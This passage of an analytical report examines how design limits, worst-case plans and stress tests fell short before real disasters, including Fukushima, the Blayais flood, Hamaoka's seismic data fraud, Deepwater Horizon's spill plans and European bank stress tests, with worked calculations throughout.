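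A month later the Tokyo District Court took that view in a shareholder lawsuit against TEPCO's former executives. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reported that the judges noted that other plants already had watertight rooms and thought TEPCO could have completed its protective measures in about two years. They ordered four executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen, roughly $90 billion.

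The executives won both main rulings in 2025. On 5 March the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former vice-presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence over deaths including those of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. A third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died. Newsday reported that the court agreed a tsunami of that size had been unforeseeable. On 6 June the Tokyo High Court cancelled the award to TEPCO and dismissed all the shareholders' claims, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

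In *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, criticises both decisions and objects that the High Court gave weight to the harm that halting the plant would do to electricity supply and prices. The judges could reasonably demand strong evidence of danger if the executives' only option was to shut the plant down, but it should take less evidence to justify installing watertight doors.

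Later rulings have followed the Supreme Court's 2022 decision on the state's liability. On 22 January 2026 the court made eight High Court judgments in evacuees' cases final, according to *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (2026), a list from Japan's education ministry, MEXT. Jiji Press' *国の賠償責任認めず 原発避難訴訟、一審判決を変更* (2024) describes one of them, in which the Osaka High Court found that a tsunami of about 15.7 metres had been predictable. The court still cleared the state, because the real earthquake was so much larger that protective measures would probably not have kept the water out. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports a similar result on 2 September, when the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO, but not the state, to pay damages to 103 evacuees. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for such damage even if it was not at fault, so TEPCO's liability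 in these cases does not settle whether it should have foreseen the flood.

### How far the estimates anticipated the tsunami

The 2008 calculation was valuable because it showed that the buildings could flood, even though it assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one in 2011. TEPCO had more than two years to act on it before the tsunami.

| | Design height, 5.7 m | Trial estimate, 15.7 m |
|---|---|---|
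| Hazard | Tsunami | Tsunami |
| Mechanism | Moderate earthquake nearby, with the buildings staying dry | Large earthquake near the trench, with water flooding the buildings |
| Scale | Less than half the real height | About the real height, but from a much smaller earthquake |
| Capabilities | Equipment had to withstand a low flood, and staff did not prepare to lose all power to a higher one | Engineers calculated the flood, but staff did not rehearse a response |
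| Action | TEPCO kept relying on the guideline | TEPCO asked for more study and built no defences against such a flood |

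## Revising design limits after Blayais and Fukushima

When a flood overwhelms a nuclear plant, or nearly does, its regulator has to decide how much to change. The simplest response is to raise the design-basis flood and require a higher wall. The regulator can also correct the method used to calculate the design-basis flood, which may change the limits at other plants too. Or it can require plants to survive a flood higher than the one their designers assumed, so that safety depends less on any single estimate. Fukushima Daiichi needed all three changes before 2011. France had faced the same choice eleven years earlier, after a much less damaging flood at Blayais.

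### The flood at Blayais

The Blayais plant has four reactors on swampy ground beside the Gironde estuary, 50 kilometres north-west of Bordeaux. *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007) reports that the plant's designers set the ground platform at 4.5 metres above the French reference sea level, based on a high tide plus a storm surge. The operator, Électricité de France (EDF), later built a dyke around the site, 5.2 metres high on the estuary side and 4.75 metres elsewhere. The design did not allow for high waves on top of high water.

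A wave that measures 2 metres from trough to crest rises roughly 1 metre above the average water level. Its crest can therefore pass over a 5.2-metre dyke when the water stands at only

5.2 − 1 = 4.2 metres.

On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm with winds of up to 200 kilometres an hour drove water up the estuary on a rising tide and raised waves of 1.5 to 2 metres. From about 9:30 pm, water washed over the dyke, mainly near Units 1 and 2. About 100,000 cubic metres came in, although the water was only about 30 centimetres deep in the north-west corner of the site. It ran through loosely covered trenches into underground galleries, burst open a fire door, and spread through pipe and cable openings that were not watertight.

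Unit 1 lost one of its two independent groups of essential cooling water pumps. The other group kept working, and any one of the unit's four pumps could supply all the water it needed. In both units, the flood also disabled the pumps that would have cooled the reactor and its containment building after a break in the main cooling circuit. Miyasaka (2021) reports in *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* that Units 2 and 4 lost their main power lines and switched to diesel generators.

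A meltdown would have required at least one other serious failure, such as a broken pipe or the loss of the remaining cooling pumps. The plant would have struggled to handle such a failure because help could not get through until about 2 am, when the roads were cleared of floodwater and fallen trees.

EDF already knew the dyke was too low. It had reassessed the site in the late 1990s and planned to raise the estuary side to 5.7 metres in 2002. The extra half-metre would have kept out some of the water, but the underground openings would still have been unsealed.

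### What France changed

A French rule of 1984 required coastal plants to withstand the highest tide combined with a storm surge expected once in 1,000 years. The rule's drafters knew that French records were too short to estimate rarer surges, so they paired the surge with another uncommon event, the highest tide, without calculating how unlikely the combination was.

This works badly if the rule omits something that tends to accompany the extreme event. Take a surge with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and waves with a 1 in 100 chance. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both in the same year would be

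1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,

and the chance of both on the same night would be smaller still. But a single storm can cause both, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 1,000. After Blayais, French engineers added 100-year waves to the full design water level at coastal sites. At river sites, where floods and strong winds are mostly unrelated, they added the waves to a somewhat lower flood.

Engineers also reconsidered what could cause a flood. Vial and Rebour describe a preliminary list meant to include every phenomenon, however rare in France. Engineers reduced it to 13 that could affect a French nuclear site. The 1984 rule had covered only five of these, and the additions included waves, heavy rain, rising groundwater and burst cooling pipes. They derived 21 hazards from these 13 phenomena, some of them combinations, and checked every plant against them. Water could cover the main platform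 at 10 of the 19 sites. Rain threatened five sites, and nine could lose their external power supply. Some of these vulnerable sites may have fallen short of the old rule as well.

The most useful change was the watertight area EDF created at every plant around the underground rooms that house the equipment needed for a safe shutdown, extending it above ground where necessary. It protects that equipment whether the water comes over a dyke, from a burst tank or up through the ground, and it does not depend on a correct estimate of the flood height. EDF also wrote procedures for a flood that affects all the reactors on a site at once and cuts off both external power and cooling water. Miyasaka reports that EDF lengthened the power cut assumed in its studies from one day to three.

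Watertight rooms work only if staff close the doors and hatches before the water arrives. Inspectors from the French nuclear regulator, ASN, later found that the Tricastin and Saint-Alban plants could not produce the completed procedure, including the checks on these barriers, from their most recent flood alert.

Rewriting the flooding rule took much longer than sealing the rooms. ASN replaced it in 2013 with a guide that defines 11 flooding situations. Five apply to every site, three to river sites and three to sites on the Atlantic coast. Operators must now include an allowance for unusually large surges, and for the rise expected before the plant's next safety review, in the sea level they assume. They must also assume a severe one-hour downpour with every drain unavailable, without having to identify a cause for the blockage.

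The guide aims for a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 a year that a flood will exceed any one situation, according to *Un nouveau guide sur la protection des installations nucléaires contre l'inondation* (2014). The chance of exceeding at least one is greater. A coastal site has eight situations to consider, and if each were exactly at the target and they never coincided, the total would be

8 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,250 a year.

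The real figure should be lower, since the situations overlap and the engineers add margins for uncertainty. But even if a plant meets the target for each flood on the list, the chance that some flood will exceed its limits is higher than that target.

World Nuclear News' *French nuclear plant weathers storm* reported that all four Blayais reactors operated normally during another severe storm, Xynthia, in February 2010. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the new protection works unless the water rose as high as in 1999.

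### What reached other countries before 2011

News of the flood travelled quickly. Miyasaka cites a report dated 6 January 2000 in the Japanese edition of the trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week*. French specialists also described their findings abroad, including at a conference in Bulgaria, where they presented *Generic results and conclusions of re-evaluating the flooding protection* (Vial, Rebour and colleagues, 2002), and at an international workshop on tsunamis in 2007.

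Miyasaka, who used to work at the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, writes that Japanese nuclear journals and reports rarely mentioned Blayais or the Madras plant in India, where the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 submerged a pump motor and forced a reactor to shut down.

At Blayais, the water spread underground, reached more than one reactor and disabled backup safety equipment. How it behaved inside the plant was relevant to nuclear plants anywhere, although a Japanese engineer could reasonably have considered the French water levels irrelevant, since storms in the Gironde are no guide to tsunamis off Fukushima.

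Under Japanese design guidance, engineers did not need to consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, on the grounds that workers could restore the lines or repair the generators. In practice, designers prepared for a blackout of about 30 minutes. In 1993, 18 years before the Fukushima accident, a Japanese government working group pointed out that France and the United States required plants to prepare for longer blackouts. It called for training and for studies of individual plants. Miyasaka, writing after the accident, complains that everyone forgot this advice.

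### The responses to Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, 15 European Union countries, Switzerland and Ukraine carried out "stress tests" on their nuclear plants. For flooding, operators were supposed to assume water slightly above the design basis, then raise the assumed level step by step until they found the point at which safety equipment would fail.

Few countries examined a flood well above the design basis. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) found that many had dismissed one as too unlikely to examine. That may be true of some sites that are very high or far inland. At other sites the dismissal was strange, because such a flood at Fukushima had prompted the review.

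Operators did much better when the test named no cause. Reviewers asked them to assume that a plant had lost all its power, its cooling water or both, and to work out how it would respond. Nearly all of them did this properly. Nobody could avoid the question by arguing that the flood, storm or earthquake responsible was improbable. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reported that in four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after such a loss.

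France later required a "hardened safety core" at its plants, a small set of equipment that must keep working after hazards well beyond the design basis. It includes a last-resort diesel generator, an emergency water supply and separate controls. The idea already existed elsewhere. The Peer Review Board counted some form of hardened core at over a third of European plants, although the Commission found fully independent systems in protected locations in only four countries.

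EDF has also continued to raise its walls. Its file for a public inquiry in 2025, *Enquête Publique du réacteur n° 1 de Blayais*, describes a new maximum water level that allows for rising seas. EDF had already raised the roughly 3-kilometre dyke and was raising a further kilometre of wall against waves.

France is slowly fitting the remaining parts of the hardened core during the safety reviews held when reactors are about 40 years old. By the end of 2025, 25 of the 32 smaller French reactors had started or completed the long shutdown for this review, according to ASNR, the body that replaced ASN that year. In July 2025, ASNR set the conditions for the next larger class of reactors to continue operating. It lists their shutdowns from 2026 to 2034, the last of them 23 years after Fukushima.

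In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every plant in March 2012 to recalculate its flood hazards with the methods used for new reactors. At most sites the result exceeded the old design basis for at least one kind of flood, often from heavy local rain. The Commission also ordered plants to be able to keep their fuel cool even if every reactor on the site lost all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at once. Operators bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry keeps more in two national depots. Plants already had some portable equipment because the Commission had told them, after the attacks of September 2001, to prepare for losing large areas to explosions or fire.

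Commission staff proposed that operators protect the portable equipment against the recalculated flood levels. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to require protection only against the original design basis, and to decide plant by plant whether the new estimates justified more. This limits the cost, but a flood above the old limit could also disable the equipment bought for such a flood.

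Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) issued standards in July 2013 that also apply to existing plants. They require a design-basis tsunami that reflects the latest science, and backup power and cooling in case an accident goes beyond the design basis. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, TEPCO considered submarine landslides and earthquakes in which several faults break together. This corrected one of the errors in its estimates for Fukushima Daiichi. The resulting tsunami would climb to 7.6 metres. Units 6 and 7 stand at 12 metres, which leaves

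12 − 7.6 = 4.4 metres

to spare, and a seawall 15 metres above sea level protects the lower ground around Units 1 to 4. The margin looks ample. But at Fukushima Daiichi the trial estimate of 2008 was about 2.75 times the existing design height, and an error of the same proportion here would mean a tsunami of nearly 21 metres. The better method makes such an error less likely, though no calculation of this kind can rule it out.

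| | Limit | Method | Protection above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| France after Blayais | Higher dykes and walls at exposed sites | Waves and other causes added, then a new guide in 2013 | Watertight rooms, longer power cuts assumed |
| European stress tests | Advice to use a 1-in-10,000-year flood | Advice to reassess hazards at least every 10 years | Loss of power and cooling studied whatever the cause |
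| United States | Old design basis mostly kept | Floods recalculated with current methods | Portable pumps and generators |
| Japan | New design-basis tsunamis | Linked faults and landslides considered | Backup power and cooling |

### Raising the limit or surviving an excess

A high wall works without anyone having to operate it. Portable pumps help only if staff can reach them, move them through debris and connect them in time, which may not be possible when a reactor has less than an hour. For floods that engineers can estimate well, keeping the water out should therefore come first.

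The objection to relying on flood walls is that any height may prove too low when scientists next revise their flood estimates, and each increase costs more money. A wall also protects only against floods, whereas a protected generator is useful after a flood, a fire or a power grid failure.

Surviving an excess is not cheap either. The European Commission, using French estimates, put the cost of safety improvements after the stress tests at €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or €10 billion to €25 billion for the EU's 132 reactors. Consider an upgrade that costs €100 million at a reactor with 20 years left to run, and an accident that would cost €100 billion, roughly the damages that a Japanese court once ordered TEPCO's executives to pay. Ignoring interest, the upgrade pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of the accident by at least

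€100 million ÷ €100 billion ÷ 20 = 1/20,000.

If floods exceed the plant's limit once in 10,000 years, the upgrade would have to prevent a meltdown in half of them, a demanding standard if floods are the only concern. If the limit is wrong and floods exceed it once in 1,000 years, preventing a meltdown in one of every 20 would be enough. The case for preparing to survive a flood above the limit therefore depends largely on how far one trusts the limit, and Blayais and Fukushima give good reason to doubt it. The case is strongest where a little extra water would disable everything at once.

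This approach still requires numerical limits, such as how high to store the portable pumps. EDF's hardened core has to withstand an earthquake 50% stronger than the one used to assess the plant's safety, or one expected once in 20,000 years, whichever is more severe. In effect, France has set a second, higher limit for a small amount of equipment, which costs much less than rebuilding the whole plant to that standard.

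### The dispute over Hamaoka

All these rules depend on the operator doing the calculation it describes to the regulator. Chubu Electric did not do this for its Hamaoka plant in Japan. The dispute over Hamaoka concerns earthquake shaking, not flooding, but the design basis for shaking also comes from a model.

In 2019 the company told the NRA that it would calculate sets of 20 ground-motion estimates under different conditions and use one estimate to represent each set, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*. The Star's *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026) reported that from about 2018 the company had deliberately chosen estimates that were not average, and so may have underestimated the shaking. For example, if the average of 20 simulations were 1,200 gal (a unit of acceleration) and an engineer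 chose one at 1,000, the requirement would fall by a sixth even though the assumed earthquake stayed the same.

The NRA did not notice the problem, and in September 2023 it accepted the company's estimate of 1,200 gal. ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* gives this figure as the maximum for the site. The NRA learned of the problem from a whistleblower in February 2025 and suspended its review of the plant in December 2025. Kamisawa's *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026) discusses the report that Chubu Electric submitted on 31 March 2026 about the fabrication.

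On 1 July the regulator's staff announced that the fraud had continued after their investigation began, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reported that the company had also overwritten data and that the NRA's chairman said he suspected a cover-up. Possible penalties include refusing to let the reactors restart and revoking the plant's permit.

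A second limit would not necessarily have protected Hamaoka from such a fraud. If a regulator sets the level for emergency equipment at 50% above the design basis, falsely reporting a design basis of 1,000 gal instead of 1,200 lowers the requirement from 1,800 gal to 1,500. The French alternative of a 20,000-year earthquake offers some protection, but only if someone calculates it independently of the design basis.

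## The worst case in offshore oil spill plans before Deepwater Horizon

BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico released less oil each day than the company had told its regulator it could handle, whereas the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was more than twice the plant's design height. On 20 April 2010 an explosion killed 11 men on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling Macondo in 5,000 feet of water about 50 miles off Louisiana. The rig sank two days later. Oil flowed from the seabed until 15 July, when BP closed a valve on a cap it had fitted to the well.

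### How an operator calculated the worst case

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The act required offshore operators to plan for a worst-case discharge, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal offshore regulator, approved the plans. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011), the operator of an exploration well had to calculate the daily flow from a blowout and explain how it would cope if the flow lasted 30 days. If a reservoir's characteristics are unknown, the rule, as published by FindLaw, requires the operator to base the calculation on a similar reservoir nearby and justify the choice.

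Engineers estimate the flow from the pressure in the reservoir and how easily oil moves through the rock, and they assume a completely open hole. In the simplest version, flow is proportional to the difference in pressure between the rock and the well. If an invented reservoir yields 40 barrels a day for each pound per square inch of difference, and the difference is 3,000 pounds, the worst-case discharge is

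40 × 3,000 = 120,000 barrels a day.

A fuller calculation allows for friction in the well, which slows the flow. Before drilling, both inputs are educated guesses, so a regulator needs to see them to check the answer. BP gave MMS neither its inputs nor its method, but MMS approved the figures.

### Three figures for the flow

| | Barrels a day |
|---|---|
| BP's regional response plan, June 2009 | 250,000 |
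| BP's exploration plan for Macondo, February 2009 | 162,000 |
| Government estimate of the real flow, August 2010 | 62,000 at first, 53,000 by 15 July |

The regional plan covered all of BP's operations in the Gulf, and its worst-case figure was for the well that BP considered most threatening, in a different block of seabed from Macondo. BP's *Initial Exploration Plan Mississippi Canyon Block 252* (2009) cites an even higher figure, 300,000 barrels, from an earlier version of the regional plan. Based on the government estimate, which has a margin of 10% either way, BP's worst case for Macondo was about 2.6 times the actual daily flow, and the worst case in its regional plan was about four times the actual flow.

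The total was no surprise either. Thirty days at the Macondo figure would have released

30 × 162,000 = 4.86 million barrels,

and the government estimated that the well released about 4.9 million over 87 days. BP called that estimate much too high, and Hart Energy reports that a court later put the spill at just over 3 million barrels. If BP was right, the spill was even further inside its plan.

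BP's figure was also cautious for this well. Government scientists who modelled the reservoir afterwards calculated a worst case of 118,000 barrels a day. The real flow was probably lower because the oil had to pass through damaged equipment and, at first, a bent pipe.

BP's worst-case estimate for the Macondo well, 162,000 barrels a day, was below the regional figure, so the company did not have to revise its response plan. It certified that it could respond "to the maximum extent practicable" to a worst-case discharge. Under the heading for a blowout scenario, it wrote that none was required. The Christian Science Monitor's *Offshore drilling disaster* reports that MMS had exempted certain projects in the central Gulf from that requirement two years before the accident.

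### What stood behind the figures

BP's regional plan listed skimmers with a combined "effective daily recovery capacity" of almost 492,000 barrels, which on paper was nearly twice the company's own worst case. Operators calculated each skimmer's capacity as a fifth of the volume its manufacturer said it could handle in 24 hours.

According to the U.S. Coast Guard, skimmers recovered about 3% of the oil:

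4.9 million × 0.03 ÷ 87 ≈ 1,700 barrels a day,

or roughly a third of 1% of the listed capacity. The comparison is a little unfair, because the capacity includes water picked up with the oil. If half the liquid was water, as the reviewers assumed, the skimmers still achieved less than 1%.

They failed for several ordinary reasons. To protect the crowded site above the well, responders kept skimmers at least five miles away, and by the time the oil had travelled that far it was too thin to collect efficiently. Many skimmers could not work in waves above 3 feet, and many of the 69 skimming systems that BP's contractors listed were suitable only for water near the shore. Spotter aircraft could not speak to the skimming vessels by radio, so crews often worked on the thinnest patches. The plan's storage was too small as well. It provided for about 62,000 barrels on the skimming vessels and 237,500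 elsewhere offshore, which skimmers running at their listed capacity would fill in

(62,000 + 237,500) ÷ 492,000 × 24 ≈ 15 hours,

unless crews could separate the water and pour it back.

Devices that captured oil at the well did far better, collecting about 17%. The rules did not require any, and BP built most of them after the blowout. Engineers had used the same approach in 1979, when the Ixtoc well blew out in 160 feet of water off Mexico and flowed for ten months. They lowered a steel "sombrero" over the leak and eventually caught about a fifth of the daily flow. Nobody had developed the idea into equipment that an operator could keep ready for deep water. *Oil Spill Response and Containment*, from the drilling contractors' association IADC, restates the finding that BP and the industry had no proven way to contain a deepwater blowout quickly, except to close the blowout preventer, the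 set of valves on the seabed. At Macondo, those valves had failed to seal the well.

Errors in the plans suggest that nobody had read them closely. BP's regional plan listed walruses, seals, sea lions and sea otters among the wildlife to protect, none of which live in the Gulf. Congressman Edward Markey pointed out at a hearing in June 2010 that three other oil companies' plans also mentioned walruses. BP's exploration plan for Macondo listed the correct animals but gave inconsistent distances from shore. It put the site 48 miles out in some passages, 190 miles in others, and within ten miles of the coast in one sentence.

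BP argued that because the well was 48 miles offshore, significant harm to beaches or wetlands was unlikely. It cited MMS's environmental research, which found little risk to the coast. In its 2007 review of leasing in the Gulf, MMS estimated that a large spill would most likely be 4,600 barrels. Macondo initially released that much in less than two hours. MMS assessed the harm from this far smaller spill even though it accepted a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day in other documents.

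The government's own response plan for south-east Louisiana assumed a blowout of only 10,000 to 20,000 barrels a day. Many Coast Guard staff, including some in prominent positions in the response, had never seen BP's plan. MMS gave them the figure of 162,000 barrels a day soon after the accident, but officials announced a leak of 1,000 barrels a day and then 5,000. These low estimates affected work at the well, where responders injected dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into droplets, at a rate suited to at most 13,700 barrels a day. Interviewees told the reviewers that the estimates did not affect skimming or burning.

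A large worst-case figure helps responders prepare only if someone works out what each part of the response would achieve in a spill of that size. BP's promise to respond to the "maximum extent practicable" committed it to very little, because the rules defined that phrase by the limits of available technology. Because no technology was available to cap a deep well, BP could comply without being able to stop the oil. The reviewers found that its plan met government standards.

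### The 2002 exercise off Louisiana

The Coast Guard had rehearsed an offshore spill in the Gulf eight years before Deepwater Horizon. *Lessons Learned from 2002 Spill of National Significance (SONS) Exercise* (Zukowski, Brolin and colleagues, 2003) describes three rounds of discussion in April 2002. Local responders worked through the scenarios first. Officials in New Orleans then examined the job of the National Incident Commander, who coordinates the federal response to the largest spills. Finally, senior government and industry leaders met in Washington to discuss the problems this had raised.

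In the Gulf scenario, an explosion on a fictional ExxonMobil platform about 10 miles offshore released up to 3,000 barrels of oil, and responders needed 30 days to control the leak. The Christian Science Monitor does not make clear whether the 3,000 barrels were a daily flow or a total. Even if they were a daily flow, that was a twentieth of the flow from Deepwater Horizon. The water was also shallow, so participants did not have to consider a leak that only robots could reach.

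The organisers' findings were more useful than the exercise scenario. They included a shortage of aircraft for spreading dispersant, the lack of a clear procedure for borrowing military equipment, and confusion about the National Incident Commander's role. In their report, which the Center for Public Integrity (2010) obtained, the organisers also warned that companies would not adequately develop new response technology unless the government required it. The warning proved accurate, but the government did not act on it. Commission staff later asked five major oil companies what they had spent on clean-up research and found it hard to identify any resources, according to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010).

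Admiral Thad Allen, who played the commander in the 2002 exercise, led the response to the actual spill in 2010. He said the exercise had helped him organise the response, and that a "significant stockpile" of dispersant had been useful in the first days. But the U.S. Coast Guard found that it still had no clear plan for handling visits by politicians or for judging inventors' untested products, although both problems had been recorded in 2002.

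### The March 2010 exercise

On 24 and 25 March 2010, less than four weeks before the blowout, the Coast Guard held another national exercise in New England. Baird Maritime (2010) reported more than 600 participants from 50 agencies. In the scenario, an oil tanker and a car carrier collide in a snowstorm off Portland, Maine. Maritime Professional's *Coast Guard SONS 2010 National Exercise* (2010) puts the spill at 69,000 barrels from a cargo of 430,000, while the Center for Public Integrity puts it at 18 million gallons, about the whole cargo.

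Tankers had also dominated earlier exercises. The National Response Team's *Spill of National Significance* describes tanker accidents in the 1997 and 1998 national exercises, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Marine crude spill exercise measures agency response time* (2004) reports that the main scenario in 2004 was also a tanker accident. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, explains that the programme aimed to use "high probability" incidents, which is sensible for training people in work they will often do. But because a tanker can lose no more than its cargo, while a well keeps flowing until somebody stops it, responders who practise only on tankers don't have to work out how to stop the leak.

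The March exercise was designed to test the role of National Incident Commander, which the Coast Guard had defined only the year before. The officer who played the commander wrote in *Preparing for a worst case* (The Marine Safety Blog, 2010) that the exercise's realism had impressed him. Kelly Dietrich, a Coast Guard specialist who helped run it, credited it with a smooth transition in the real response. The government nevertheless took 11 days to appoint a commander. Only one senior official from the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the Coast Guard, had taken part in March. She found the experience invaluable during the real spill a month later, but several cabinet members who became closely involved were unfamiliar with how the country manages oil spills.

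The organisers had not finished their report when the well blew out, so nobody could have been expected to act on all of it. The 2002 findings are a fairer test, since the government had eight years to act on them.

### The industry's defence

BP and other companies had long believed that a deepwater blowout was almost impossible because several independent safeguards would all have to fail. They had some evidence for this, since large offshore spills had become rarer after 1990, a decline the U.S. Coast Guard attributes to the prevention rules of that period. Richard Ranger of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, told the Center for Public Integrity that there had been plenty of equipment in the Gulf and steady progress in responding to spills.

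Ranger was right about the equipment, but most of it was for collecting oil from the surface. The argument from safeguards is weaker. Safeguards can fail together, like generators in one basement, and a very small chance of a very expensive accident can still justify preparation. Suppose that one deepwater exploration well in 10,000 blows out beyond control, at a cost of $60 billion, roughly what BP eventually paid. The expected cost is

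$60 billion ÷ 10,000 = $6 million a well.

An industry drilling 100 such wells a year could then justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on measures that prevented most of the damage. It could also justify spending a smaller amount on a cap that only shortened the spill.

In the companies' defense, the government shared their belief. Allen wrote in the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010) that both had "underestimated the significant risks" of a blowout a mile below the surface.

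### The rules since 2010

In June 2010 the regulator began to require the data behind each worst-case figure, and its regional offices now verify the calculation. BOEM, the bureau that now reviews exploration plans, defines the worst-case flow in *Worst Case Discharge Determination* as the flow from every producible reservoir into an open well. Operators also estimate how long they would need to drill a relief well, which intercepts the damaged one so that crews can seal it. For a later well beside Macondo, Hart Energy reported a worst case of 2.23 million barrels over 109 days. In February 2026, BP revised its *Supplemental Development Operations Coordination Document* to add a worst-case table that it had originally left out.

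The larger change is that operators in deep water must now have access to a capping stack, a heavy set of valves that crews can lower onto a leaking well, and to equipment for collecting the oil. BOEMRE, the short-lived successor to MMS, held its first unannounced drill of these containment arrangements in September 2011 with Petrobras America. It was a tabletop exercise, so it tested whom the company would call, not whether the equipment worked. In 2012 Shell and an industry containment company lowered a real capping stack to the seabed in nearly 7,000 feet of water. By 2018 and 2019, unannounced exercises included relief wells and work on subsea wells, according to BSEE, the bureau that now enforces offshore safety rules.

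The older planning rule has changed much less. The requirement for a worst-case appendix was still in force in July 2026, and FindLaw shows that operators must still describe their response to a 30-day blowout and state how much oil their equipment can recover per day. The Coast Guard's reviewers had called that measure of capacity "highly inaccurate and unreliable", so an operator can still list far more skimming capacity than it would achieve, although it now has another way to stop the oil.

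### How far the plans and exercises anticipated the spill

BP's plans did best on scale, where a match was least useful without the equipment to go with it.

| | BP's plans, 2009 | Gulf exercise, 2002 | New England exercise, March 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Blowout of an exploration well | Explosion and leak at an offshore platform | Oil spill from a tanker |
| Mechanism | Uncontrolled flow, with no plan for stopping it at the seabed | Continuing leak, but in shallow water | Collision that released a limited cargo |
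| Scale | Daily flow 2.6 to 4 times too high, but for 30 days instead of 87 | At most a twentieth of the real daily flow | About one day of the real flow, by the lower estimate |
| Capabilities | Skimmers listed at capacities they never approached, and no cap for a deep well | Officials discussed command and found shortages of equipment | Participants practised command and deployed equipment, but had no well to close |
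| Action | BP met the rules and prepared no deepwater containment | Commander's role defined seven years later, advice on technology ignored | Some participants used the experience, but the report was unfinished |

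## Banks that passed a stress test and then failed

American regulators approved BP's oil spill plan, but the company could not carry it out when a real spill happened. Bank supervisors have made a similar mistake. In July 2011, European supervisors publicly reported that Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, would get through a severe downturn with more than twice the capital it needed. Less than 12 weeks later, it was close to collapse.

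A false pass occurs when supervisors declare that a bank could survive an adverse scenario and the bank then fails, either by closing or by needing a government rescue. False passes have four possible causes.

1. Wrong scenario: the real shock is worse than the one supervisors prescribed, or of a different kind.
2. Missing channel of loss: supervisors prescribe roughly the right shock but leave out one of the ways in which it costs the bank money.
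3. Bad input data: the bank starts with less capital or worse loans than its figures show.
4. Failure outside the test: the bank fails for a reason that a calculation of capital does not cover, such as a run by depositors.

### How a bank passes

Supervisors usually set the pass mark as a share of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than their full value. Take a bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If supervisors project income of €4 billion and loan losses of €8 billion over two years, it ends with

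10 + 4 − 8 = €6 billion,

or 6% if the risk-weighted assets stay the same. With a pass mark of 5%, it passes with €1 billion to spare.

An error of €2 billion anywhere in the calculation is enough to make this a false pass. A deeper recession might raise the loan losses to €10 billion. The bank might have to write down €20 billion of government bonds by a tenth, though supervisors projected no loss on them. Or its accountants might have overstated its starting capital by €2 billion. In each case the true final ratio is 4%, and readers cannot tell from the published 6% which figure was wrong.

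A run can close a bank even if the 6% figure is correct, for example if depositors ask for €40 billion in a day and the bank can raise only €25 billion in cash.

Errors in the data a bank submits do not always change its capital requirement. In *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2023), the Federal Reserve corrected its figures because Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon had submitted wrong data, but neither bank's requirement changed.

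### Three European tests

| | Test result | Failure | Interval | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Above the required capital until 30 June 2008 | Government takeover, 6 September 2008 | 68 days | Mild scenario and outdated model |
| Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland | 6.5% and 7.1% on 23 July 2010, pass mark 6% | Awaiting bailouts, November 2010 | Four months | Capital not yet raised (Allied Irish), unclear (Bank of Ireland) |
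| Dexia | 10.4% on 15 July 2011, pass mark 5% | Rescue, October 2011 | About 12 weeks | No loss from a government default |
| Banco Popular | 6.6% on 29 July 2016, no pass mark | Declared failing, 6 June 2017 | Ten months | Loss of deposits |

Allied Irish Banks passed its 2010 stress test, but the Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reported that the pass depended on the bank raising €7.4 billion, as the Irish regulator had already told it to do. Four months later, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland were both waiting for bailouts from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010).

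Bank of Ireland is harder to classify. Supervisors tested for a 12.8% write-off on Irish government debt but not a full default, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. They also used the Irish regulator's estimates of losses on property loans. The Irish state then needed a bailout of its own, so the bank lost much of the protection of a solvent government. In March 2011, Ireland's central bank ran a tougher test that covered three years instead of two.

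Dexia's failure is the most striking of the European cases, because its result was so good. On Dexia (2011)'s own result sheet, it started with €17.0 billion of capital and €140.8 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.1%. The European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* (2011) put the final ratio at 10.4%. If the risk-weighted assets had stayed the same, Dexia could have lost a further

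(10.4% − 5%) × 140.8 ≈ €7.6 billion

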